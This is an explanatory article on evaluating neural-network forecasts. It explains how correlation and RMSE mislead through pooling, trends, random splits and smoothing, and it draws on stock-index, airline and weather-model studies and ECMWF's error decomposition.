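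Meteorologists have met this problem with other scores. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. On each island, 40,000 days of temperatures and forecasts were independent random draws from that island's climate, so the skill of the forecasts should have been zero. They scored how well the forecasts predicted temperatures above zero. When they pooled the islands, three common scores rose steadily as the two climates moved apart. (R was not among them, but the mechanism is the same.)

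Hamill and Juras found a less extreme effect in real rainfall forecasts. They used 25 winters of forecasts for the continental United States and scored how well the forecasts predicted whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. A score of 0 meant no better than chance, and 1 meant perfect. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, and about 0.28 when they scored places with similar rain frequencies separately and averaged the results. The forecasts had skill, but pooling made it look about 50% higher.

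Pooling also gives more weight to the groups that vary most. In another of their examples, the islands have the same average temperature, and the forecasts are worthless on the first island but have a correlation of 0.9 with the observations on the second. If both islands vary equally, the pooled R is 0.45. If the second island's standard deviation is three times as large, the pooled R is 0.9 × 9/10, or 0.81, even though the forecasts for the first island are still worthless.

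Pooling data can also raise the coefficient of determination. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) show that the overall score can never be lower than the score on the worst part of the data, but can be higher than the score on the best part. In their example, a river model scores 0.77 on one period, 0.75 on another that contains a flood, and 0.80 on the two together. The flood raises the variance around the overall mean, and therefore the error of the baseline that the model has to beat.

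R has no such lower bound. If a network's bias differs between groups, pooling can reduce R or reverse its sign. For example, a network might output 11, 12 and 13 for targets of 1, 2 and 3 at one station, and match targets of 4, 5 and 6 exactly at another. R is then 1 at each station but −0.75 for all six cases together. Klotz and colleagues link their result to this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox.

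Whether a pooled R is misleading depends on what the user wants to know. It is a fair measure for estimating demand in a town with no meter, because a model that separates large towns from small ones is useful there. But it can mislead someone scheduling tomorrow's power stations, who already knows the size of the town.

### Trends and wandering series

A trend can raise R just as seasonality can. Suppose monthly sales rise by 1 unit a month for five years, with independent noise of standard deviation 5, and a forecast rises at the same rate with its own independent noise of the same size. In each series, the trend contributes a variance of 300 and the noise 25, so R is 300/325, or 0.92, even though the forecast cannot predict which months will be above or below the trend.

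*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) begins with the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both series mostly fell over that period, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the usual test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one, but that test assumes that each year's figures are independent of the previous year's.

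Yule then made series with no connection to each other. In one experiment he drew ten numbered cardboard wads from a bag of 300, returning each before the next draw. The running total of the numbers was a random walk of ten steps. He correlated it with a second walk made the same way, and did this 600 times. He also produced 600 correlations from purely random series, and 600 from smoother series in which a rise at one step tends to continue at the next. The table gives the shares of large correlations, counted from his published results.

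| Unrelated series, 10 values each | Beyond ±0.8 | Beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Purely random | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 12% | 3% |
| Smoother series, with runs of rises and falls | 58% | 37% |

For the smoothest series, a correlation near 1 or −1 is the most common result. A short piece of such a series usually rises or falls throughout, and any two such pieces correlate strongly, either positively or negatively. Yule thought ordinary random walks were less dangerous because their correlations were widely scattered and did not cluster near 1 or −1.

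Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, fitted a straight line between 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and applied the standard test for a relationship. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5 times in 100, but theirs did so about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated random walks as inputs, the false positive rate rose to 96%, and the average coefficient of determination, corrected for the number of inputs, was 0.59. When they used the changes in the same kind of series, the average fell to 0.01 and the false positive rate to 6%.

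They also give an example from real data, in which an earlier researcher had related British consumption to the money stock and one category of spending for 1947 to 1962. The corrected coefficient of determination was 0.99 for the levels of these series and −0.03 for their yearly changes.

More data helps only if the series keeps returning to its mean. Granger and Newbold quote a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall for the variance of R between two unrelated series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise. For $n$ values the variance is about $19.5/n$, compared with $1/n$ for independent values. A hundred successive values are then worth about five independent ones, and R has a standard deviation of about 0.44. With 1,000 values the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

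The spread of R between two independent random walks never falls to zero, however long the walks are. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, derived this spread for very long walks, and the standard deviation works out at about 0.49. Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, explains that the usual test is also more likely to find the false relationship significant as the series get longer.

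Independent random walks can also appear related under more sophisticated measures of association than R. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) tested distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and can detect both curved and straight-line relationships. It averaged 0.50 over 2,000 pairs of independent walks with 5,000 steps each, compared with 0.025 when calculated on the steps instead of the walks.

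A network's forecasts are usually more closely related to their target than church marriages are to the death rate, but its inputs can still produce a spurious fit. Given several wandering series, a network can fit the target's past closely, as the five-input regressions did. The fit may well hold up under a random split into training and test sets, because each test day then falls between training days on the same stretch of the curve, but there would be no reason to expect it to hold the following year.

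### One odd point, a curve, a narrow range

R can also hide patterns that a plot would show. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets to counter the belief, quoted in Scientific American, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example* reproduces all four. Each has 11 points, a mean x of 9, a mean y of 7.5, the same fitted line, $y = 3 + 0.5x$, and a correlation of 0.816, or 0.817 for the last one. In the first, the points are scattered around a straight line. The second follows a smooth curve, and the third is a nearly perfect line with one point far above it. In the fourth, ten points have the same x value and a single distant point creates the whole correlation.

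MSE does not distinguish the four sets either. If they are read as regression plots, with targets on the horizontal axis, each has an MSE of about 6.0, because the means, the spreads and R determine it. In the curved set, the outputs stop rising at a target of 11 and then fall, so this network would fail on the largest values. In the fourth set, removing one case leaves R undefined, which is a concern for any test year that contains a single flood. In the third set, the one point far from the line has a target of 13 and an output of 12.74, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in the set.

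R also depends on how much the targets vary. For a calibrated forecast, $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the targets. If a calibrated temperature forecast has an RMSE of 2 degrees all year round, its R is 0.97 over the whole year, when the standard deviation of temperature is 8 degrees, but 0.60 in July alone, when the standard deviation is 2.5 degrees. On a tropical island where the standard deviation is only 1.2 degrees, a calibrated forecast with an RMSE of 1 degree, half that of the first forecast, would have an R of 0.55.

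The low July R is still informative, because this forecast does not distinguish one July day from another very well. But comparing R values from places or periods with different spreads does not show which forecast has smaller errors.

### What to compute instead

For pooled data, one can subtract the known average for the season, station or product from both outputs and targets before correlating them. This lowers R in the two-season example from 0.86 to 0. Weather forecasters' anomaly correlation works on the same principle. R can also be calculated separately within each group, but small groups give erratic values. In Yule's purely random series, with ten values each, R had a standard deviation of 0.32. Hamill and Juras add a quick check, scoring a forecast known to have no skill to see whether it gets zero.

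For wandering series, Granger and Newbold recommend working with changes as well as levels, but warn that this does not solve every problem. The correlation between predicted and actual changes depends on how the predicted change is calculated. For the best forecast of the 0.95 series, the correlation is 0.16 if the predicted change is measured from the last *observed* value to the new output. If the change is measured from the previous output instead, the correlation is −0.025, which would make a useful forecast look worthless.

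The correlation of changes also has a weakness, because the predicted and actual changes both contain the last observed value. Forecasting the mean every time also gives 0.16 on this series, because its predicted change, like the best forecast's, is always towards the mean. On pure noise, the changes predicted by forecasting the mean have a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes. This reflects a real pattern, since a high value in noise is usually followed by a lower one, but predicting that doesn't require a network.

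This is why a forecast should first be compared with persistence, and also with the mean where values return to it quickly. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, lists association, which R measures, separately from skill, and names persistence among the reference forecasts for judging skill. A reader can learn very little from an R of 0.95 without the R and error of the persistence forecast for comparison.

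Constructed series cannot show how often persistence, trends or pooling account for the R values of published forecasts. The 0.95 series was built so that only its last value helps predict the next one, which left no other useful pattern for a network to find. Real prices, river flows and power loads may contain such patterns, and only tests on real data can determine whether a network finds them.

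## Experiments on real series: networks compared with a no-change forecast

Many papers try to forecast stock indices, so these are a natural place to test whether networks can improve on a no-change forecast. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It forecasts the daily close one day ahead and compares every model with a forecast that repeats the latest close.

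### The S&P 500 from 2006 to 2025

The models had nine inputs: the latest close, five economic and market figures such as the federal funds rate and the unemployment rate, and three indicators that traders calculate from past prices. Five models were linear regressions. The rest were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, in this case over five days. Some were plain recurrent networks (RNNs), and others were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have extra gates that control what the memory keeps.

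Sitaula and Opitz trained the models on about 3,840 days up to September 2021 and tested them on the 966 trading days that followed. Because a network's result depends partly on its random starting weights, they trained each of 24 network designs 30 times and averaged the scores. The table shows the best design in each family, except for the one-layer RNN, where it shows the steadiest of the good designs. MAPE is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the target.

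| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | MAPE | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Linear regression (Lasso) | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.847% | 0.9971 |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.881% | 0.9970 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| Worst design (RNN, one layer) | 58.79 | 0.922% | 0.9967 |

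No design beat persistence on average. The closest, the three-layer RNN, had an RMSE 1.5% higher. (The paper's text gives this network 54.62 in one place, where the table has 53.97, but both are above 53.16.)

Persistence does have the highest R, but the differences are tiny. The worst design has an RMSE 11% higher than that of persistence, and its R is only 0.0006 lower. Rounded to three decimals, every R in the study is 0.997. The standard deviation of the index over the test period is roughly 720 points, so errors of 50 or 60 points barely affect the correlation. Even a forecast with twice the error of persistence would have an R of at least 0.989.

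Sitaula and Opitz accept that R does little to distinguish models on a series like this, and rely on RMSE and MAPE. They also describe an R near 1 as a sign of "strong directional agreement", which is misleading here because persistence has the highest R in the table and never forecasts a move in either direction.

Sitaula and Opitz then averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs, and separately those of ten three-layer RNNs, which lowered the RMSE to 53.90 and 53.71. A Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two forecasts' errors is larger than chance would explain, found no significant difference from persistence for either group (p = 0.18 and p = 0.25). The experiment doesn't show that the networks are worse, since 966 days are too few to detect a difference of about 1%. However, the networks were still slightly less accurate than persistence even though Sitaula and Opitz had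 picked these two designs by their results on the same test days, which favours the networks.

### How an error of 55 points becomes 34

The same paper examines three practices that make published stock forecasts look better than they are. One is smoothing the prices used for scoring. Many researchers apply wavelet denoising, which removes small, fast fluctuations from a series. Sitaula and Opitz consider it legitimate to denoise training targets, but if the test targets are denoised too, the RMSE measures the distance to prices that never occurred. They estimate the effect at 10 to 20 index points.

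A rough calculation shows why it is so large. Suppose the index is a random walk, and someone replaces each test close with the average of that day's close and the closes on either side. If persistence still uses the previous day's actual close, its error is now two-thirds of the test day's move plus a third of the next day's. Its RMSE falls by a quarter, from 53 points to about 40, although the forecast is the same. Smoothing the inputs as well lowers the RMSE to about 31, because the previous day's smoothed value already includes a third of the test day's close.

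Another practice is to train a network many times and report the best run. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the reported RMSE by 1 to 3 points, which fits their data. For most designs the standard deviation between runs was between 0.3 and 1.4 points, and the lowest of 30 runs is typically about two standard deviations below the average. The best of the 180 one-layer RNN runs had an RMSE of 52.99, just below that of the persistence forecast, though the designs in that family had average RMSEs between 56 and 59.

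Leaving out persistence doesn't change a network's score, but readers then can't judge whether the score is good. An error of 55 points sounds excellent for an index that stood at about 4,500 to 6,000. According to Sitaula and Opitz, the three practices together can lower the reported error from 55 points to 34, about 36% below the error of persistence on real prices. They give these figures as estimates, without a table of the runs behind them.

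Sitaula and Opitz mainly compare their results with *Predicting stock market index using LSTM*, a 2022 paper by Bhandari and colleagues. It forecast the same index from the same kinds of inputs and reported that a single-layer LSTM beat deeper ones on RMSE, MAPE and R. In the new test the single-layer LSTM is still ahead, at 54.06 against 54.41, but the gap is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of one design. Among plain RNNs the deeper networks did better. Persistence beats every network in both rankings, so neither ranking matters much to a forecaster. Sitaula and Opitz don't show which of the three practices, if any, affected the 2022 figures, so their result casts doubt on the value of the forecasts without explaining the reported errors.

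### A close fit and a poor forecast

Researchers had seen networks fit well and forecast badly long before LSTMs became popular. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield (1998) used the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, a famous series that rises over the years and has a strong seasonal pattern. They trained networks on the first eleven years and forecast 1960 in two ways. The one-month-ahead forecasts used the true figures up to the month before. The year-ahead forecasts used true figures only up to December 1959, and the model's own forecasts served as inputs for later months.

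The table converts their sums of squared errors into RMSEs, in thousands of passengers, and adds the persistence forecast, calculated from the published passenger figures. Lag 1 is the previous month and lag 12 is the same month a year earlier.

| Forecast | Fitted parameters | Fit, to 1959 | 1960, one month ahead | 1960, year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1 to 13 | 61 | 5 | 31 | 59 |
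| Network, lags 1 to 4 | 13 | 25 | 29 | 221 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Box-Jenkins model | 2 | 10 | 19 | 18 |
| Last year's growth repeated | 0 | – | 24 | 42 |
| Persistence | 0 | – | 53 | 103 |

The network with 61 weights was trained on only 119 months. It fitted them twice as closely as any other model in the table but forecast 1960 less accurately than a rule with no fitted parameters, which assumes that each month changes by the same percentage as it did a year earlier. The small network, with sensibly chosen inputs, did about as well as the Box-Jenkins model, a standard statistical model for seasonal series. The test covered only 12 months, and when Faraway and Chatfield extended it to 18, no network forecast as well as the Box-Jenkins model.

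### Pooling the training cases into R

The airline figures also show that a single score covering training and test cases together, such as R in the "All" panel of MATLAB's regression plot, can favor an overfitted network. Over all 131 months, the overfitted 61-weight network has an RMSE of about 10.3 thousand passengers, and the six-weight network about 11.3 thousand. The larger network therefore has the higher coefficient of determination on the combined data and will normally have the higher R too. But on the 12 months that were real forecasts, its one-month-ahead error was 50% larger than the small network's.

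### Random splits

A separate test panel is more informative only if the test cases are new to the network. MATLAB divides data at random by default, even for time series, although MathWorks also provides a function that divides data into contiguous blocks. In *Is there a way to change dividerand to divideblock* (2015), a user who wanted to forecast stock closing prices asked on the company's help forum how to avoid the random division. In another thread, *Does 'dividerand' really destroy time series data autocorrelations*, users worked out that the software keeps the series in order and only masks scattered cases when it calculates each set's score. The network therefore usually trains on the days on either side of a test day. The test day's true value is also an input for the following day, which is a training case 70% of the time.

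The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) trained an LSTM on four years of daily temperatures. After 50 rounds of training, its average RMSE was 1.63 degrees with a random split and 1.78 with a chronological one. They also studied a subtler leak, which occurs when researchers cut the series into short input windows before dividing it, so that some windows overlap the boundary between training and test data. This leak lowered the apparent RMSE by up to 20.5% in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, but usually by less than 5% with a single split.

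Leaks are worse when many rows of data describe the same event. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall at weather stations in Bangladesh, one model given only the station and the date had a coefficient of determination of 0.19 for the next day's rain under a random split. The figure fell to 0.08 when the test days came after the training days, and to -0.01 for stations outside the training data. With a random split, about 80% of the other stations' records for a test day were in the training set, so the model could learn whether that day was wet.

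*Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) found a much larger drop in a model of how long ships stay in port. The coefficient of determination was 0.82 when rows were split at random, which implies an R of at least 0.9. It was 0.20 when all the rows for one ship's stay were kept on the same side of the split. This model and the rainfall model were both random forests, which average many decision trees, but a flexible network can memorise an event in the same way.

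Comparing the training and test panels, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't reveal this problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian ship from readings taken every second. With a random split, all six models had similar scores on the training and test sets. With a chronological split, the training and test scores of the tree-based models diverged sharply, and the ranking of the two model families reversed.

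Random splits do little harm when the data contain hardly any pattern to leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) compares random and time-ordered evaluation on 92 foreign-exchange data sets and finds almost no difference. On 14 other data sets with real dates, the average difference was 0.023 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. A chronological split is still the safer choice, since it takes little extra work and researchers rarely know beforehand which kind of data they have.

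### One step ahead, with the true past supplied

A chronological test can still be easier than the forecasting the network will be used for. MathWorks' *Fit Time Series Data Using the Neural Net Time Series App* describes an open-loop arrangement, in which the network receives the true past values of the series as inputs. In closed loop, it receives its own earlier outputs instead. Open loop makes training faster and the inputs more accurate. MathWorks' *Design Time Series NARX Feedback Neural Networks* explains that validation and testing also run in open loop, so the app's R values are for one-step-ahead forecasts.

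This test, which Sitaula and Opitz ran, is fair for someone who needs tomorrow's value and will know today's. But a power company that needs a forecast for each hour of next week doesn't have the intermediate values. Unless its network produces the whole week at once, the network has to run in closed loop, where an error at one step affects the inputs to the next. The displayed R doesn't measure the network's accuracy in closed loop.

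In the airline experiment, the network that used only the last four months had an error of 29 thousand passengers in open loop, which might pass for a usable forecast. In closed loop its error was 221 thousand, in a year when monthly totals averaged about 476 thousand. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, describe an earlier study by Teräsvirta and colleagues in which the forecasts of unconstrained networks of this type tended to explode. Error doesn't always grow with a longer horizon, though. The six-weight airline network was slightly more accurate over the year ahead than one month ahead, which can happen by chance in a test of 12 months.

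MathWorks calls the closed-loop run "a more stringent test". In its example, a network models the position of a magnet held up by an electromagnet, and the closed-loop output stays very close to the true position for 900 steps. This task is much easier than most forecasts because the magnet obeys fixed physical laws and the network receives the true voltage at every step. The example code also turns off data division, so the 900 steps come from data the network trained on.

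### Larger comparisons and newer models

One method can beat another on a single series by luck, so forecasters prefer to test on many. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning ones on 1,045 monthly series, mostly from business and economics. They began the study because they could not get the details needed to replicate a 2017 paper whose stock forecasts looked too accurate, given that stock prices are close to a random walk.

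The last 18 months of each series were held back for testing. For forecasts one month ahead, the six most accurate methods were all statistical. A no-change forecast adjusted for the season beat half of the machine-learning methods, and the best-known kind of neural network beat it by only 0.19 percentage points. That network fitted the past data better than ARIMA, the statistical family that includes the Box-Jenkins model, with a fitting error of 2.11% against 2.59%, but its forecast error was higher, at 8.39% against 7.19%. The three methods that fitted the past data most closely were among the worst forecasters.

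Makridakis and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for longer series or for data with stronger nonlinear patterns. The series had at most 126 months, which is very little data to train a network, and each network learnt from only one series. Machine learning methods did better in later competitions. A hybrid of a recurrent network and a classical smoothing method won the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series. In the M5 competition of 2020, on retail sales at Walmart, the leading entries relied mainly on decision trees trained across many products at once.

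Since then, developers have trained large networks on enormous collections of series and applied them to new ones without further training. Google released TimesFM-3, which has 330 million weights, in August 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, tested it on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes, forecasting 12 steps ahead. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods won overall. The main advantage of TimesFM-3 was that its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given type and length of series, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error for some type and length. On seasonal series that suited automatic ARIMA and had at least four yearly cycles, ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

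Most tests of these models may use data the models were trained on, a problem the simulations avoid. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 401 data sets used to evaluate them, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training collection. A good score on a public data set may therefore partly reflect performance on training data, as the pooled R does. On 101 economic series recorded after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

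Networks can do much better than persistence when the data contain a strong regular pattern. In the airline test, persistence has an R of only about 0.75 on the 1960 figures, and the six-weight network's one-month-ahead RMSE is more than 60% lower than that of persistence. Networks also do well on energy data. In *FETS Benchmark* (2026), pretrained networks outperformed tree-based models on all but one measure, although the researchers had tuned the tree-based models for each task.

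Daily share prices are close to the opposite extreme, because traders act on any pattern they find and so tend to remove it. Some results on prices still depend on the choice of baseline. On Bitcoin prices in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), six of seven pretrained models had smaller errors than a seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. That is a weak baseline for a price, because the latest value is usually a far better forecast.

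The S&P 500 experiment is limited to one index and one test period, and it leaves out attention-based networks, the type that most large language models now use. It also forecasts the level of the index, and Sitaula and Opitz suggest that daily returns, volatility or prices within the day might be easier to forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke's results for S&P 500 futures support this for volatility.

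## Weather, river and market forecasting: how correlation is used in practice

Every model reached an R of 0.997 on the S&P 500, which is an extreme case of a problem that weather and river forecasts share. To deal with it, weather services routinely subtract the normal value for the season before they calculate a correlation, river modellers mostly prefer a skill score, and investors correlate returns instead of prices.

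### The anomaly correlation

A forecast map of July temperatures will correlate strongly with the observed map even if the forecast is poor, because both have a warm Sahara and a cold Antarctic. Meteorologists therefore subtract the normal value from both, usually an average over many years for that place and time of year. The remainder is the anomaly, and the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies is the anomaly correlation:

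$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum (y_i-c_i)(t_i-c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum (y_i-c_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum (t_i-c_i)^2}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the normal value at place $i$. In the standard version, meteorologists also subtract the map-wide average from the forecast anomalies and from the observed anomalies.

*Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025) describes how ECMWF, the European weather centre, calculates the anomaly correlation. The centre calculates a value for each forecast across points on a map at a single time, then averages the values over many forecasts. It weights each point by the area it represents, because a regular grid of latitude and longitude crowds points together near the poles. The anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast has unusually warm and cold areas, or highs and lows, in the right places. It compares places on the same day, whereas the R value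 of a time series compares one day with another.

Forecasters usually treat an anomaly correlation of 0.6 as the limit of a useful forecast. This threshold comes from experience, which showed that forecasts have some skill for the largest weather patterns up to about the lead time at which the score falls to 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 can be derived mathematically. If forecast anomalies have no overall bias and vary as much as the observed ones, the MSE is $2(1-R)\,s_t^2$, where R is the anomaly correlation and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the observed anomalies. At R = 0.5 this equals $s_t^2$, the same MSE as forecasting normal weather every day. At R = 0 the RMSE is 41% higher than that of forecasting normal weather.

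Murphy and Epstein applied their decomposition to a small sample of forecasts of geopotential height (the height at which air pressure falls to a given value) from the American MRF model, for one to ten days ahead. Beyond about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill (the squared anomaly correlation), mainly because of conditional bias. The model still forecast highs and lows at full strength when it could no longer predict where they would be. Murphy and Epstein described the loss of skill as the penalty for retaining unpredictable features.

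When a forecast varies exactly as much as the weather, Murphy's formula reduces to a skill of $2R-1$.

| Anomaly correlation | Potential skill | Skill with realistic variability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | -0.40 |

For the first few days the two columns hardly differ, and the anomaly correlation is a good guide to the error. By the time the correlation has fallen to 60%, squaring it gives nearly twice the true skill.

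The score also depends on the weather itself. When conditions are close to normal, the anomalies are small and the correlation is often low. When a large high-pressure system blocks the usual westerly flow for a week or two, the anomalies are large and the correlation can be high. RMSE tends to go the other way, because larger anomalies allow larger errors. The same model can therefore score better than it did the previous winter on one measure and worse on the other, which is a good reason for weather services to publish both.

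Seasonal forecasters also report the components of their skill score separately. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, with text from 2005 and 2007, covers forecasts for periods from 30 days to two years ahead. Forecasting centres calculate a skill score against normal conditions. For every point on a 2.5-degree grid, they also supply the correlation, the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the observed one, and the bias, each with an estimate of its statistical significance. They do this so that anyone who feeds the forecasts into a regional model can correct the amplitude or the bias at each point.

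Centres calculate the terms from raw forecasts if possible, and they don't mix results from different seasons. Significance estimates matter because a 30-year record contains only 30 winters, and with so few cases the correlation between unrelated series has a standard deviation of nearly 0.2. The WMO text also advises against plain persistence as a reference for squared error at this range, because it is too easy to beat. The optional alternative is damped persistence, which multiplies the current anomaly by its past correlation with the later one. The same method gave the best forecast for the constructed series with a correlation of 0.95.

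### Neural weather models and smooth forecasts

Neural weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of global weather based on observations and a physical model. Their developers usually report RMSE and anomaly correlation together, and the two mostly agree. *One2N* (2026) describes a model with a grid spacing of 0.07 degrees, or roughly 8 km. The model's RMSE ten days ahead was 16 to 31% lower than that of Pangu-Weather, an earlier neural model, for all 15 combinations of variable and height in the lower atmosphere. Compared with NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with neural networks, its RMSE ranged from 2.5% higher to 0.6% lower, and its anomaly correlation was broadly similar.

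*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that the British Met Office's FastNet had a higher anomaly correlation than the office's physical model for every variable and region compared, except sea-level pressure in the southern hemisphere. The comparison is a little loose because FastNet's targets came from ERA5 and the physical model's came from its own analysis of the weather. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) combines the two kinds of model, using a version of ECMWF's physical model whose large-scale patterns follow the centre's neural forecast. Its scores for temperature and wind improved by up to 33% in anomaly correlation and up to 20% in RMSE, but near the surface the gains were at most 10% and 8%.

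RMSE rankings are harder to interpret at longer lead times. In *Learning to Advect* (2026), which compared forecasts for 2020, a model called PARADIS had the lowest RMSE up to five days ahead for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level (about 5.5 km up). Further ahead, the models Baguan and Aurora had lower errors for several variables, but their forecasts had also become smoother.

The smoothness comes from the training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that a model trained to minimise squared error learns the conditional mean, which for the weather is the average of all the futures that could follow from today's conditions. Averaging preserves a large low-pressure system, which is in roughly the same place in all of these futures, but reduces a line of thunderstorms to a faint blur because its position differs in each one.

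*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured small-scale variation in the forecasts of ten neural weather models. By day 5, the seven models trained on squared error had all lost some of this variation, although their designs differed widely. They had only about half of the real variance at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 they had only about half at 1,300 km. The three models trained on other objectives kept their small-scale variation.

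Forecasters know the underlying problem as the double penalty. If a model puts a storm slightly to one side of its true position, squared error counts the storm that didn't happen and also the one that the model missed, as *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) explains. For a wave-shaped feature of amplitude $A$ that is out of position by an angle $\varphi$, the squared error is $A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$. Leaving the wave out altogether costs only $A^2/2$. Leaving it out is therefore the better bet once the position is wrong by more than a sixth of a wavelength, which for a 500 km wave is about 80 km. (*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* puts the threshold at about half a wavelength, but by its own formula a wave that far out of place has four times the squared error of no wave at all.)

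Smoothing a forecast can improve its anomaly correlation as well as its RMSE. Suppose the observed anomalies have a variance of 1, with 0.8 from large weather systems that the model forecasts perfectly and 0.2 from small features that it cannot place at all. The first forecast in the table includes small features of realistic strength in random positions. The second is the same forecast with every anomaly reduced by 20%, and the third leaves out the small features.

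| Forecast | Standard deviation | ACC | RMSE | Information Error | Noise Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic detail | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All anomalies cut by 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Small features left out | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Shrinking every anomaly by the same factor lowers the RMSE slightly and doesn't change the correlation. Removing the small features improves both by a wide margin, because they added variance to the forecast without making it agree any better with the observations.

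The drawback is that the third forecast predicts too few extremes. If the anomalies are normally distributed, the real weather is more than three standard deviations above normal 0.135% of the time, but the third forecast exceeds that level only 0.04% of the time. Its output would therefore contain less than a third of the true number of dangerous heat events. The problem is worse for rain than for heat, because heavy rain often comes from small systems. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that neural models did substantially better on extreme temperatures than on extreme rainfall, though it attributes this partly to ERA5, which represents small-scale rain processes poorly.

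Smoothing still has its uses, and the third forecast is clearly the right one for a farmer who wants the single best guess of the temperature a week from Thursday. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* also treats smoothing as a trade-off and notes that it helps neural models stay stable over long runs. But a storm forecaster may prefer the detail even when it is misplaced. *Forecast verification*, an online guide written largely by meteorologists, gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast would score poorly on most standard measures but would be very useful to someone writing the public bulletin.

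Adding realistic detail to a forecast can greatly increase its RMSE. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) compares a model that includes random variation with its deterministic predecessor. Five days ahead, a single forecast of the 500 hPa height from the new model had an RMSE of 63 m, against 40 m for the old one. Averaging several of the new model's runs reduced its error to about 47 m, 17% above the old model's, and after about a week the averaged forecast had the lower error. If the real weather behaves like one more run of the model, a single run should have about 1.41 times the error of the average over many runs. Here the ratio is about 1.35, so most of the extra error is what random detail would be expected to add, and the new model's forecasts contain nearly as much information about the coming weather as the old model's.

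### ECMWF's Information Error and Noise Error

Bonavita and Geer want to separate a real improvement in a forecast from one that comes from weaker anomalies. They adapt a method that Feng, Toth, Zhang and Peña published in 2024. With the average anomaly removed, the error splits into two parts:

$$\text{IE} = \left|s_t - R\,s_o\right| \qquad\qquad \text{NE} = s_o\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

Information Error (IE) is the part of the observed anomaly pattern that the forecast misses or overshoots, and Noise Error (NE) is the part of the forecast that is unrelated to the observed pattern. Their squares add up to the mean squared error. In the table above, cutting all anomalies by 20% lowers the RMSE but raises the Information Error from 0.20 to 0.36. Bonavita and Geer argue that a lower RMSE means a better forecast only if the Information Error has not increased.

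ECMWF can use this check when it changes its model. In one test, its developers reduced unrealistically strong vertical mixing in the stratosphere. The RMSE rose in some places outside the tropics, which would normally count against the change. But nearly all of the increase was Noise Error, and the model's variability became more realistic.

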